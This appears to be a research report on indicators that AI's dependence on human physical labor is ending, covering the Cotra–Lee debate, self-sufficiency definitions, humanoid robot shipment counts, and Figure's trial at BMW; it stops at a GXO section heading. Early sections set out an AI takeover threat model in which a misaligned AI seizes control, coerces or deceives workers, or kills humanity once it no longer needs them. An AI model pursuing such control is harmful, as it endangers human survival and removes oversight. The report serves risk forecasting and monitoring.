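# Indicators that AI's dependence on human physical labor is ending

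## Why AI still needs human workers, and what would show that it no longer does

An AI system such as a chatbot or a coding agent is a program that runs on specialized computer chips, usually thousands of them in one data center. The chips need constant electricity and cooling, and they wear out. People built and maintain the data center and the plant that powers it. People also staff the factories that make the chips (called fabs), the companies that build the fabs' machines, and the mines that supply the raw materials. Together, these operations and the transport between them make up the AI production stack.

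Much of the human work that AI depends on is manual, and it is done all over the world. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate for the magazine *Asterisk*, covers some of it. The debaters were Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, robots and self-driving cars. Lee's examples were mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace fiber-optic cable, and moving through crawl spaces to connect it. When a machine breaks down at night in a chip factory, someone on shift has to fix it. If a material comes from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine. Software can tell these workers what to do, but a person still has to be there to do the job.

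AI's dependence on human physical labor gives people some protection against a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with humanity's. If such a system killed everyone, power plants would fail with nobody to repair them, the data centers would lose power, and the system would soon stop running. Most goals are easier to pursue while running, so a system able to plan ahead would have an incentive to keep its human maintainers alive. This incentive would not protect people from a system that plans badly or one whose goals do not require it to survive. It is also a much weaker reason to avoid ruling people than to avoid killing them.

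Cotra herself thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over and keep control of the world while people still did the key physical jobs, and that they could manipulate or force people into doing them. She therefore warns against waiting for AI to become independent of human labor before putting safeguards in place. The end of that dependence would remove one obstacle to a hostile AI causing human extinction.

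### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra (2026) defines the end of AI's dependence on human workers in *Self-sufficient AI*, a January post for her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She calls a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power supply and robots that support them, self-sufficient if the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human dropped dead.

To do without human workers, AIs would first have to run robots that maintain their power supply, chips and buildings. To multiply, they might begin by making their code more efficient so that more copies fit on the same hardware, but those gains would run out. They would then need robots to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, construct buildings for the chips and add new sources of power. In the long run, they would also have to find substitutes for scarce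 materials and guard against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra says today's systems cannot sustain themselves this way.

The definition also depends on what people have built and handed over. An AI might have the skills to run a power grid through robots, but if people were still doing that work when they died, there might not be enough robots to take over before the grid failed. Cotra counts this as an advantage of her definition, because she expects the handover to follow soon after the skills exist. She argues that AI companies and chipmakers are lightly regulated and quick to adopt new technology, so regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks should delay them by no more than a couple of years. If a supplier was slow to change, an AI company could try to do the supplier's work itself.

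At least one large AI company talks as if it intends to end AI's dependence on human physical labor. According to *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive said in October 2026 that the company would direct its robotics program toward building data centers. Altman described AI-controlled robots that run chip factories, build turbines or solar panels, and build data centers, and he called self-replicating data centers "within grasp". His interviewer, the Stripe co-founder John Collison, asked whether permits and parts were holding up construction more than labor was. Altman answered that robots could make more of the parts, which would solve the shortage "over a long period of time". He also complained that memory makers are still wary of adding factories because they remember nearly going bankrupt from building too many. Such caution could slow the shift to robot labor even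 where robots can do the work.

### Taking the people away

Machines already do most of the heavy work in many industries, but their contribution is a poor measure of how much those industries still depend on people. Cotra (2026) illustrates this with farming in *Six milestones for AI automation*. She thinks yields would fall by well over 90% if farmers had to give up their tractors, weeders and tillers and work like medieval peasants, which would mean that machinery multiplies the harvest more than tenfold. But if nobody could do any farm work, the harvest would be zero even with all those machines, just as it would have been a thousand years ago. The two losses do not have to add up to 100%, because people and machines make each other more productive.

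Cotra's three thresholds are based on the removal test, which estimates how far output would fall without the people. Let *Y* be a sector's present output, with people and machines together. Let *P* be what the people could produce without the AIs, and *M* what the AIs and their machines could produce without the people. The sector reaches adequacy when *M* rises above zero, however slightly. It reaches parity when *M* passes *P*, so that losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing the people. It reaches supremacy when *M* passes *Y*, so that output would rise if the people left. Cotra's example of supremacy is chess, where anyone who wanted the most wins per dollar would leave the human out of the team.

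In farming, *P* is less than a tenth of *Y*. A century of better tractors raised *Y* greatly but left *M* at zero.

Adequacy in AI production is close to self-sufficiency but not quite the same. Suppose, for illustration, that a chip industry makes 100 units a year while 20 wear out. If machines alone could make one unit a year, the industry would have reached adequacy, but without people the stock of working chips would shrink every year until none were left to run the AIs. A self-sufficient AI needs *M*, the output of machines alone, to be at least as large as the wear in every link of the stack at once.

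Cotra applies the thresholds to two sectors that she expects to set the pace for the others: AI research and AI production (the whole stack). Her April post dates each, and *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, repeats two of them. Her median date for parity is early 2030 in AI research and mid-2032 in AI production. The Redwood post gives its own median of late 2034 for a similar milestone, but that milestone also requires AIs to matter more than people in fighting wars. The post also makes the parity test a little more concrete by comparing the loss of all human workers with a return to the AI of 2020.

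The designers of a warning system would want to know how much time separates the two milestones. Subtracting the dates, early 2030 and mid-2032, gives about two and a half years, which is misleadingly long. Redwood points out that the typical gap between two such milestones is shorter than the gap between their median dates, because each date carries a small chance of a very long delay and those chances accumulate in the later one. For a different pair of milestones, the Redwood author's medians are about three and a half years apart, but the author expects the actual wait to be about 1.75 years.

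At the end of the Planned Obsolescence version of the same post, Cotra explains why she expects a short gap. She expects AI research to reach parity a couple of years after adequacy, and supremacy within another year. The resulting AIs would learn new skills, including operating robots, mining and making semiconductors, from far less data than today's systems need. On this account, most of the difficulty lies in the software, and the main remaining work would be installing AI in enough places and building enough actuators, the parts and machines that turn commands into physical movement.

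### Counting the people who cannot be spared

Nobody can run the removal test on a real industry. Cotra adds that adequacy could arrive unnoticed, since no company would hand a sector to machines that could barely run it. She also expects a confusing period in which robots are everywhere, people still do odd jobs throughout the stack, and nobody can tell whether those people are irreplaceable.

In the debate with Lee, Cotra asked for a detailed map of what people and robots do at each step of the AI production stack. The map would be used to estimate how many people the stack needs, which can in principle be counted. She asked how many humans could drop dead today without affecting the AIs. She guesses that sustaining the current AI population takes tens of millions of people. Lee did not dispute this, but neither of them had a count, and Cotra described the mapping as a research project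 that someone could do.

A hostile AI would find it very hard to bribe, deceive or threaten tens of millions of people across many countries and trades into working for it after a disaster. If the AI stack needed only a few thousand workers, or a few hundred, Cotra argues, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors would be enough. Each tenfold drop from a million workers to 1,000 would therefore increase the danger, even if AI never became fully self-sufficient.

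A count of the workers AI still needs depends on which skills are counted, over what period, and where the AI stack ends. Cotra distinguishes workers with rare expertise from people who could do the job with a camera on their head and an AI giving instructions through an earpiece. Lee agrees that an AI could direct a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could replace the workers, although he hopes people would not put up with it. If that is right, the number of experts the stack needs could collapse while the total number of workers hardly changes. The period matters because keeping existing chips running for a month takes far fewer people than replacing them for twenty years. The hardest decision is where the stack ends. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, said she found it very hard to separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy. Fab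 workers need food, and their machines contain thousands of parts from firms outside the AI industry. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots, which can take on many different tasks without being re-engineered for each, would have to cover most of this long tail of supporting work.

### Two forecasts, and the last few percent

Cotra wrote in January 2026 that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She gave it a 2.5% chance of arriving before the end of 2026, according to an automatic summary that the Effective Altruism Forum attached to her predictions for Planned Obsolescence. In the debate she put the chance at 50% within ten years, which is somewhat later than one might expect given her mid-2032 median for production parity. The difference may exist because self-sufficiency, unlike parity, requires enough output to replace whatever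 wears out. It may also just reflect how loose these guesses are.

In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (August 2026), she scored her predictions about particular tasks and judged that AI was reaching them 30 to 50% faster than she had expected. She did not think this should automatically raise her odds on the extreme milestones, partly because she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which AI does disproportionately well on. Another reason for caution is that her tasks came from playing games, organizing events, making videos, designing games and mathematics, and none of them required a machine to move anything in the physical world.

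Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within twenty years at less than 10%. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. He reasons mostly from experience with machines that looked ready and then spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where the delivery company Starship was using small wheeled robots to carry lunches along the sidewalk. They worked, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still far from everywhere. Lee doesn't know exactly why, but he suspects some mix of repair costs, the human labor needed to look after the robots, and thin margins. Even after somebody builds a humanoid robot with all the abilities of a person, he expects it to take another ten to twenty years before there are 100 million or a billion that are cheap and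 easy to repair.

Part of the disagreement is about whether today's robots mark the start of the growth in production. Cotra asked Lee whether it would be right to extrapolate if everyone agreed that the robots' bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. He accepted that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production takes off. If factories make 10,000 adequate robots this year, a round figure from the debate, and double their output annually, the total built would pass ten million in about nine years, 100 million in a little over twelve and a billion in about sixteen. Those dates are not wildly far from either forecast. Which forecast they support depends on how many robots the stack needs and whether today's machines should be counted.

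Lee thinks robots' bodies are not good enough, mainly because they are not durable. He argues that a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week has to go back to the factory, which is uneconomical however many robots are made. He also doubts the robots' hands are good enough. Cotra leans towards thinking that the bodies are closer to adequate than the software that controls them, and that robots will quickly become useful once the software improves. They also disagree about how much of the unwritten know-how inside fabs AI could learn, and whether replacing fab workers would be worth the cost. Lee wondered whether people are what limits a fab's output. Cotra replied that TSMC, the dominant maker of advanced chips, is not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects, and that there will be strong pressure to build more fabs.

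Lee's argument about the last few percent of the work is the most relevant to measurement. He expects cheap specialized machines, such as an arm bolted to a factory floor or a self-driving truck, to take over 95 to 99% of a job. A person would do the rest, such as carrying parts to the arm, unloading the truck or repairing the machines. Companies would then expand production by adding both machines and people. If each unit of output needs only 1% of the labor it used to, but output grows a hundredfold, the number of workers is the same as before. And if the remaining 1% includes a step that nothing else can perform, removing the people still stops production, so an industry could be 99% automated and still fail the removal test completely.

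Cotra accepts that specialized machines may do much to reduce the need for human labor, and that the remaining tasks may require humanoids or something more exotic. She would count it as progress towards self-sufficiency if robots of any kind took over more of the tasks in the AI stack, and as a sign of slower progress if they did not. She would also want to graph the quality of robot hands and the rate at which factories produce humanoids. If general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years, she would push back her dates for the robot path.

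Lee treats humanoid robots as an early warning sign. If robotics advanced rapidly but very few humanoids were in production, that would suggest to him that people will keep an essential role. He would conclude that he was wrong if the number of humanoids grew rapidly, even with mediocre hands, provided that they were cheap and reliable, because people could redesign machines to suit them, with bigger knobs for example. So if a mine halved its workforce by using driverless trucks and no humanoids, Cotra would become more confident in her forecast, while Lee's view would change little.

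AI might also stop depending on human labor in a way that none of these measures would catch. Cotra thinks that highly intelligent systems might skip robots by directing laboratory research towards tiny self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological, and she finds it hard to assign this a very low probability. Lee does not rule it out, but he thinks it could take decades.

### Four questions for any indicator

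Nobody has drawn Cotra's map, so anyone watching for the end of the dependence has to rely on partial figures that companies, statistical agencies and research groups publish for other purposes. Four questions help judge how useful a figure is.

An indicator can track machines added or people removed. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates plausible production rates for humanoids, robotic arms, drones and other machines. Such estimates show how quickly the machines available for AI to control could multiply, which matters to both sides of the debate. But a new robot may work beside a person as a tractor does, raising output without changing the result of the removal test. Worker-hours per tonne of ore or per wafer are a more direct measure. They can still fall while the total number of workers holds steady, as Lee's argument shows, so they need to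 be read with a headcount.

It also matters whether a measure changes before the dependence ends (a leading indicator) or only afterwards (a lagging indicator). If Cotra is right that AI research will be automated before robots are rolled out, robot software should improve and robot production should rise well before the number of indispensable people falls. That number is the most worth knowing, but it could be the last to fall, and by then there might be little time to act.

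An indicator is weaker evidence when its publisher can inflate it. Altman, who has said that self-replicating data centers are within grasp, runs a company that benefits when investors and customers believe him. Robot makers similarly benefit from announcing orders, or from filming a robot at work without mentioning who was controlling it. Payrolls and regulators' accident records are harder to manipulate, though a company can still move workers off its payroll by hiring contractors.

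It also matters whether the figure covers AI's whole supply chain or only one link. The chain can run without people only when every link can, so the least automated link sets the limit, and an average across all the links would hide it. A data center built and maintained by robots would still lose power if its power plant needed a crew and had none. Altman's list of work for robots includes chip factories, turbines, solar panels and data centers, but not mines.

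## Humanoid robot shipments in 2025 and 2026: how many, and who buys them

The number of humanoid robots, which Lee treats as an early warning sign, is growing rapidly. Estimates of 2025 shipments run from about 13,000 to about 18,000. Makers shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, according to figures from the market research firm Counterpoint Research that IT Home (2026), a Chinese technology news site, reported in December. Firms' counts differ by thousands of units, and most buyers so far have wanted the robots for shows, research or training data.

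### Four counts of the same six months

Most public figures on humanoid sales come from market research firms, which release totals and sell the detailed tables to clients. For the first half of 2026, Smart Analytics Global estimated about 19,100 shipments worldwide, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, reported IDC's count of nearly 25,000. The highest figure comes from a Chinese industry group, the Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance, which claims over 30,000 for Chinese vendors alone (ChinaTechNews, 2026). Including foreign makers would add little to that total, since Chinese companies shipped at least 95% of the robots in both IDC's and Smart Analytics Global's counts.

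The table gives each firm's rounded figures for the first half of 2026 for the two largest makers, the Chinese companies AgiBot and Unitree. The last column is the rest of each firm's total.

| Firm | Total | AgiBot | Unitree | All other makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | 4,800 |
| Counterpoint Research | 22,000 | 9,700 | 7,000 | 5,300 |
| IDC | 25,000 | 8,600 | 5,000 | 11,400 |

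IDC counts fewer robots from each of the two leading makers than Counterpoint does, but its total is higher because it counts about twice as many from all other makers. Counterpoint's and Smart Analytics Global's estimates differ mostly in size. Both firms rank the same five makers in the same order, according to a comparison on Counterpoint Research's website.

Part of the gap may come from what each firm calls a humanoid. IDC has the clearest definition, which Tarre (2026) reports in *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025*. It covers machines of human-like or semi-human form, typically with a torso, a head and two arms, and includes full-size two-legged robots, smaller two-legged robots and robots on wheels. Counterpoint gives no definition on the public page for its *Global Humanoid Robot Shipment Tracker & Forecasts Q4 2025* (2026), although its rankings include Galbot,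 which makes a two-armed robot on wheels. Smart Analytics Global mentions that some makers prefer wheels but doesn't make clear whether it counts all wheeled robots. Whether a firm counts them matters a good deal, because 17 of the 37 new humanoid models that companies launched worldwide in the first quarter of 2026 had wheels, according to the website CNMRA.

AgiBot led the world in shipments of full-size humanoids in 2025 with only 1,300 robots, according to Zhang (2026), *IDC报告:2025年全球人形机器人出货量激增508%*. IDC counts a humanoid as full-size if it is at least 1.5 meters tall. The 1,300 were about a quarter of the roughly 5,000 humanoids IDC credited to AgiBot that year, so the rest were shorter or on wheels. Buyers accept small two-legged robots in entertainment, education and research because those uses require little lifting, but a robot that carries parts or changes a pump has to lift more.

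The firms also differ over when a robot counts as shipped. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026) ranks the carmaker Tesla fifth, with nearly 5% of the total, or nearly 800 robots. In its figures for the same year, IDC describes Tesla's humanoid as still in internal testing. Omdia put Tesla's shipments at a few hundred or less, according to Fortune (2026). The bank Morgan Stanley's forecast for China covers only external sales, excluding prototypes, pre-order trials and robots that makers use themselves, according to a report on the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) website.

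Counterpoint called its 2025 total "installations" and its 2026 totals "shipments", but appears to treat the two as one series. It expects more than 50,000 shipments in 2026, which it calls growth of 210%, implying a 2025 figure of about 16,000. None of the firms has fully explained the differences, and IDC tells prospective clients that the robotics market has no standardized benchmark.

### How fast the number is growing

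Comparing counts from different sources gives misleading growth rates. Smart Analytics Global estimates that roughly 5,100 robots shipped in the first half of 2025, according to TechNode (2026). Compared with that estimate, the Chinese alliance's count of 30,000 for the first half of 2026 implies that shipments grew about sixfold in a year, but Smart Analytics Global's own figures show less than fourfold growth.

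Shipments that grow by a factor *g* in twelve months double every 12 × ln 2 / ln *g* months. Smart Analytics Global's two figures give a factor of about 3.7 and a doubling time of a little over six months. Counterpoint reports growth of nearly 300%, or nearly a factor of four, which means doubling about every six months. IDC reports 432% growth, a factor of 5.3, which means doubling about every five months. Denain and Rivière, writing for the research group Epoch AI, estimated from 2022–2025 data that yearly humanoid production doubled every six months. The firms agree much better about growth than about totals, and their figures for early 2026 fit the 2022–2025 trend.

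Growth has probably slowed since early 2025. IDC's percentages imply that about 4,700 robots shipped in the first half of 2025 and about 13,300 in the second. Shipments nearly tripled between those halves, then less than doubled to 25,000 in the first half of 2026. Growth held up longer in Counterpoint's figures, but shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were just over 16,000, up from an average of 11,000 a quarter in the first half. That is a doubling time of roughly eight months. One quarter is weak evidence, particularly when a single company can move the total. Counterpoint's market shares imply that the Chinese maker UBTECH went from shipping about 1,000 robots in the first half to about 3,200 in the third quarter, after launching a lifelike new model for reception desks and exhibitions. They also imply that AgiBot's shipments hardly changed from its quarterly average in the first half.

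Forecasters have tended to underestimate shipments for the year ahead. Fortune reported in June that Morgan Stanley's analysts expected China's humanoid sales to reach around 28,000 in 2026, and TrendForce's *Humanoid Robot Quarterly Report* (2026) forecast 107% growth in Chinese shipments. Definitions differ, but Counterpoint's worldwide total for nine months was already well over twice its total for all of 2025. Longer-range forecasts imply that growth will slow sharply. Smart Analytics Global expects nearly 60,000 shipments in 2026 and thinks they could reach 500,000 in 2030, doubling about every sixteen months. IDC has raised its 2030 forecast from more than 510,000 to more than 750,000.

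If production kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Denain and Rivière, who made this calculation, consider it much more speculative than their projections for other robots, because it is easier to keep doubling from a few hundred robots to a few thousand than from 500,000 to a million. They also think most current buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, so current demand may be a poor guide to how many robots companies would buy to do useful work. They still give the trend some weight because humanoids are growing faster than many products did at a similar stage, and makers have not yet invested much in automated production lines. They also discuss limits on faster growth, such as factory construction and the supply of precision gears.

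### Humanoids beside other robots

Humanoids are still a tiny share of the robots made worldwide. The table shows Denain and Rivière's estimates for five kinds of machine. A quadruped is a four-legged robot, often called a robot dog.

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 | Main uses or buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months | research, marketing |
| Quadrupeds | about 81,000 | 10 months | inspection, security, surveillance |
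| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 98 months | electronics and car factories |
| Wheeled robots | about 33 million | 42 months | mostly vacuum cleaners |
| Drones | about 16 million | 33 months | several, including military |

Denain and Rivière trust the quadruped trend more than the humanoid one because it starts from a larger base and buyers have practical uses for quadrupeds. The doubling times for drones and household vacuums are based on far more units, but most of those machines cannot repair a power line or load a furnace.

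Robotic arms are the most relevant comparison with humanoids for judging AI's dependence on human labor. Lee bases his forecast on specialized machines, including these arms. Annual arm production was already nearing the hundreds of thousands in the 1990s. In 2025, makers produced about 35 arms for every humanoid, but arm production takes about eight years to double. At that pace, it grows by roughly 50,000 arms a year, about the number of humanoids that Counterpoint expected makers to ship in all of 2026.

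Production of robot arms can accelerate when demand does, as it did in the 2010s, when Chinese manufacturing set off new growth after a long plateau. China now has the world's largest installed base of industrial robots, according to *Embodied AI*, by the think tank MERICS. If factories were starting to replace many more people with specialized machines, arm production might accelerate again before humanoid shipments rose. The figures to 2025 show no such acceleration.

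### Who buys them

According to Counterpoint, more than 60% of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment and performance or to data production and research. About 19% went to service and guidance, which includes shops and reception work. Manufacturing took 13% and warehousing 5%, together about 4,000 of the 22,000 robots shipped.

IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) similarly estimates that performances, education, data collection and guided tours accounted for more than 85% of deployments in 2025. For the first half of 2026, Koetsier reports that about 69% of shipments went to labs, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centers, down from 83.8% a year earlier. These "data centers" are probably places that record robots in action, not buildings full of AI chips.

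Companies also buy humanoids to produce data, which they sell or use themselves. Software learns to control a robot's body partly from recordings of real robots handling real objects, and such recordings are scarce. AgiBot has built its own data factory, where robots are run through tasks to produce them. Data production brought in 22% of worldwide humanoid revenue in 2025, second only to entertainment at 26%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots*. Robots used this way replace nobody now and may even create work for the people who run them. But if Cotra is right that most of the difficulty lies in software, they could do more to end AI's dependence on people than the same number of robots carrying boxes.

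Smart Analytics Global, by contrast, puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70% of shipments in the first half of 2026, up from about 50% a year earlier. Counterpoint's shares for manufacturing, warehousing and service add up to only 37%. Much of the difference could be explained if "commercial" included paid performances or data factories. But Smart Analytics Global seems to treat performances separately, at least when it describes Unitree's customers, so the conflict may be real. Counterpoint's figures are more believable because IDC's are similar and because Counterpoint specifies which uses it counts.

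Ethan Qi, an associate director at Counterpoint, said service and guidance were the main source of growth in the third quarter, with sizable deployments in theme parks, tourist attractions, pharmacies and reception areas. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots at the Chimelong theme parks in China by the end of the year. Qi said deployments in manufacturing and warehousing were still at the proof-of-concept stage, and he expected clearer growth there in the first half of 2027. This is a much slower start than Counterpoint expected in January, when it forecast that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72% of all humanoid installations in 2027.

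Unitree, which recently listed its shares in Shanghai, has sold thousands of humanoids, but not many to employers. Its main product is the G1, and its customers are largely researchers, teachers and software developers. Counterpoint found that Unitree had a smaller share of commercial service customers than its rivals and still relied mostly on small orders for entertainment and research. It still shipped 26.1% of the world's humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, just behind AgiBot. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, has said he expects commercial services to adopt robots faster than households or industry, according to Global Times, a Chinese newspaper.

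Buyers' locations also matter, because producing AI without people would require robots in every country that hosts part of the process. Chinese customers took about 78% of the humanoids in IDC's first-half count and more than 85% in Smart Analytics Global's. The numbers outside China are very small. IDC found that the American makers Apptronik, Figure AI and Agility Robotics shipped only tens of units in 2025, mostly for pilot tests.

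### Robots made, shipped and used

Makers often announce production milestones, which are easy to confuse with sales. On November 8, 2026, the Chinese company PrimeBOT said it had produced its 10,000th personal robot, two weeks after announcing its 5,000th, Global Times reported. PrimeBOT began delivering robots to customers on October 1, in seven Chinese cities, at prices starting from 19,999 yuan (about $3,000). Ten thousand robots would equal more than 60% of the worldwide total that Counterpoint counted for the third quarter, but the announcement did not include the number of robots delivered to buyers. PrimeBOT's robots are also cheap home companions, which do not replace maintenance workers.

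AgiBot's announcements match outside counts better. The company said it had made 20,000 humanoids by September 2026, according to Global Times (2026). Counterpoint's figures imply that AgiBot shipped about 5,100 in 2025, 9,700 in the first half of 2026 and 4,600 in the third quarter, a total of 19,400. If both sets of figures are right, AgiBot has few unsold robots. The match would be weaker evidence if Counterpoint relied on AgiBot's own reports, and Counterpoint does not say how it obtains its numbers.

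Figures for Unitree are less certain. In January, Omdia put the company's 2025 shipments at 4,200, according to TechNode (2026), but five months later Fortune attributed a figure of over 5,000 to Omdia. Wang has said that Unitree has produced between 10,000 and 20,000 G1 robots since May 2024. Financial accounts are harder to inflate, and Unitree's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 rose by about 56%. Counterpoint estimates that Unitree shipped more than twice as many humanoids in those nine months as in all of 2025. Revenue may have grown more slowly than shipments because prices fell, or because sales of Unitree's robot dogs, which the accounts also include, were slow.

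Production forecasts for 2026 are well above shipment forecasts. China expects its factories to make more than 100,000 humanoids that year, while Counterpoint and Smart Analytics Global forecast between 50,000 and 60,000 shipments worldwide. Some of the difference may be unsold robots. Linda Sui, the founder of Smart Analytics Global, has warned that consolidation will hit companies that expanded capacity before demand was proven. IDC estimated that customers had ordered more than 35,000 humanoids by the end of 2025, a year in which makers shipped about 18,000.

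Even a delivered robot may do little work. *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025, but commercial deployments remain limited* (2026), from the research firm Interact Analysis, describes a large gap between the number of robots produced and the number in commercial use. The market analyst Marco Wang expects large-scale commercial use only after 2032. He forecasts just over 700,000 shipments for real-world applications in 2035, fewer than IDC now expects for all purposes in 2030.

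The number of humanoids still limits how much human work they could be doing. Counterpoint's figures add up to about 54,000 humanoids from the start of 2025 to September 2026. A robot that worked all 168 hours of the week at a person's pace would cover about four full-time jobs, so if none had broken down and all of them worked perfectly, they could do the work of about 230,000 people. Even if AI needs only ten million workers, the low end of Cotra's guess, that is a little over 2% of them. The real figure is surely far lower, since most of these robots are in labs, on stages or in shops.

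A ceiling of this kind rises with the number of robots. About 2.4 million humanoids working around the clock would cover ten million jobs. The total number of robots would reach that level around the middle of 2029 if it doubled every six months, or about the end of 2033 if it doubled every sixteen months, in line with Smart Analytics Global's forecast. Until then, a count of humanoids can rule out the possibility that they have replaced the people in the AI stack, although it cannot rule out that arms, driverless trucks or other machines have done so. After that, shipment figures are not enough, and evidence has to come from the places where the robots are supposed to be working, on how many hours they work, how often they fail and whether they have replaced any workers.

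## Humanoid robots on factory and warehouse floors: Figure at BMW, Digit at GXO and Tesla's Optimus

Few companies that use humanoids have published numbers on the work the robots do. Robot makers use the word "deployment" for a robot that lifted a box on film, a robot on a paid customer trial, and a robot that has loaded the same machine every weekday for two years, though only the last of these has taken over a job.

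A deployment is commercial when a customer pays for the work the robot completes, the robot works the site's ordinary shifts, and it stays after the trial ends. In a demonstration, the maker chooses the task and timing and can film as many attempts as it likes. In a paid pilot, the customer is mostly buying information, so it may tolerate slow work and having the maker's engineers on hand. A customer that keeps the robot when it could give the job back to a person has weighed these drawbacks and still prefers the robot, which is much harder for a maker to stage.

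BMW Group, the German carmaker, follows a fixed sequence before deciding whether to use a robot permanently. Its staff assess the robot on paper, test it in the robot maker's laboratory on tasks from BMW plants, test it briefly in a real plant, and only then begin a pilot. A robot that completes the pilot may still not be deployed permanently.

### Figure's robots at BMW's Spartanburg plant

Figure AI, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, announced a commercial agreement with BMW in January 2024. The agreement tied payment and progress to milestones, but neither company has explained how, and they did not disclose the price or the length of the contract. That year the company's second model, Figure 02, spent several weeks at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, putting sheet-metal parts into fixtures. The robots had left by the time BMW called the test a success. Torka, writing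 for BMW in *Successful test of humanoid robots at BMW Group Plant Spartanburg*, said the company had no definite timetable for bringing any back.

Figure 02 was at the plant again by February 2025, when Figure AI's chief executive, Brett Adcock, wrote on LinkedIn that a "fleet" of robots was performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. Del Rey (2025) asked BMW about this claim for *Is the CEO of the heavily funded humanoid robot startup Figure AI...*. BMW's spokesperson said that only one robot worked in the plant at a time, and that it was practicing outside production hours. In March the robot moved into live production, still alone and doing the same task. BMW would not say whether several robots were taking turns, though Assembly Magazine (2025) later reported that there were two.

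A worker at this station takes sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and sets them on a welding fixture. Robot arms then weld the parts and feed them into the main line. Automated carts already bring almost all the material to the line, so the worker links one set of machines to another. Lee expects people to keep this kind of work, and one of his examples was carrying parts to an arm bolted to the floor. Figure 02 was therefore attempting what remained of a job that specialized machines had mostly taken over. BMW chose the body shop for the trial because it was already highly automated and its staff were used to new machines, so the result may not apply to a mine or a crawl space.

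Figure AI's trial at BMW was over by late November 2025. In *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, Figure AI reported ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, more than 1,250 hours of running time and more than 90,000 parts loaded. BMW endorsed the same totals in February 2026, but it may have taken them from Figure AI's logs, and it also benefits from looking advanced.

The totals are at least consistent. Each welding cycle needs three parts, so 90,000 parts are enough for 30,000 cycles, or one for each of the 30,000 cars in the headline. "Contributed to" a car therefore means placing three pieces of metal and walking about 40 steps.

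Dividing the hours by the cycles gives an average of 150 seconds per cycle. Figure AI's stated requirement was 84 seconds, with at most 37 for loading. The robot may have been too slow, the welding line may have sent it work less often than every 84 seconds, or the 1,250 hours may include pauses. The average doesn't prove that the robot missed its target, but neither company has published evidence that the robot met it.

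Figure AI also aimed to place all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles per shift, and to need no interventions, where a person has to pause or reset the robot. It published no results for either target. But it wrote that every logged intervention had shaped its next model, which implies that interventions occurred and that it has a count of them.

Figure AI gave slightly more detail on hardware failures, calling them minimal and naming the forearm as the part that failed most often. The forearm has to fit three directions of movement into a small space while staying cool, and in Figure 02 it also held a circuit board that relayed signals between the main computer and the wrist motors. The next model, Figure 03, has neither the board nor the moving cables around it. Lee's worry about durability concerned such joints, but without a count of failures or repair hours, the trial can't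 show whether that worry was justified.

Figure AI is the only source for the cycle-time requirement, the accuracy and intervention targets, and the account of the forearm. BMW confirms the shifts, hours, parts, steps and cars, and says the robot worked safely and placed parts to within millimeters.

Figure AI says the trial lasted eleven months and BMW says ten, but 1,250 hours is only 125 ten-hour shifts, or about six months of weekdays. If the welding line set the pace, the robot saved one person 1,250 hours of work, a little over seven months of a full-time job. If the robot set the pace, it did what a worker keeping to the 84-second cycle would have done in about 700 hours. These are gross savings, before subtracting the time people spent looking after the robot.

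Figure AI then withdrew the robots because it was retiring the Figure 02 model. In June 2026, BMW Group (2026) announced that Figure 03 would start at Spartanburg on a different job. Parts arrive unsorted in large containers, and the robot places them in a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. An automated vehicle then takes the trolley to the assembly workers. A reporter for Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Retooling & Maintenance at BMW* watched the robot do this at the plant. Neither company has announced that Figure 03 will also take over the sheet-metal loading, the one job where it would have had a record to build on.

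By the three conditions, Spartanburg was a pilot, and BMW also calls it one. The robot worked ordinary shifts, but nobody has disclosed what BMW paid, and the robot did not stay. The second project does suggest that BMW learned something it valued. BMW has also begun work with Hexagon's AEON, a humanoid that moves on wheels, at its plant in Leipzig, Germany, where it planned a pilot from summer 2026 in battery assembly and component manufacturing. So far BMW has started new trials on new tasks, and using ten robots on a task that one had already mastered would be a stronger sign of progress.

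### Digit at a GXO warehouse

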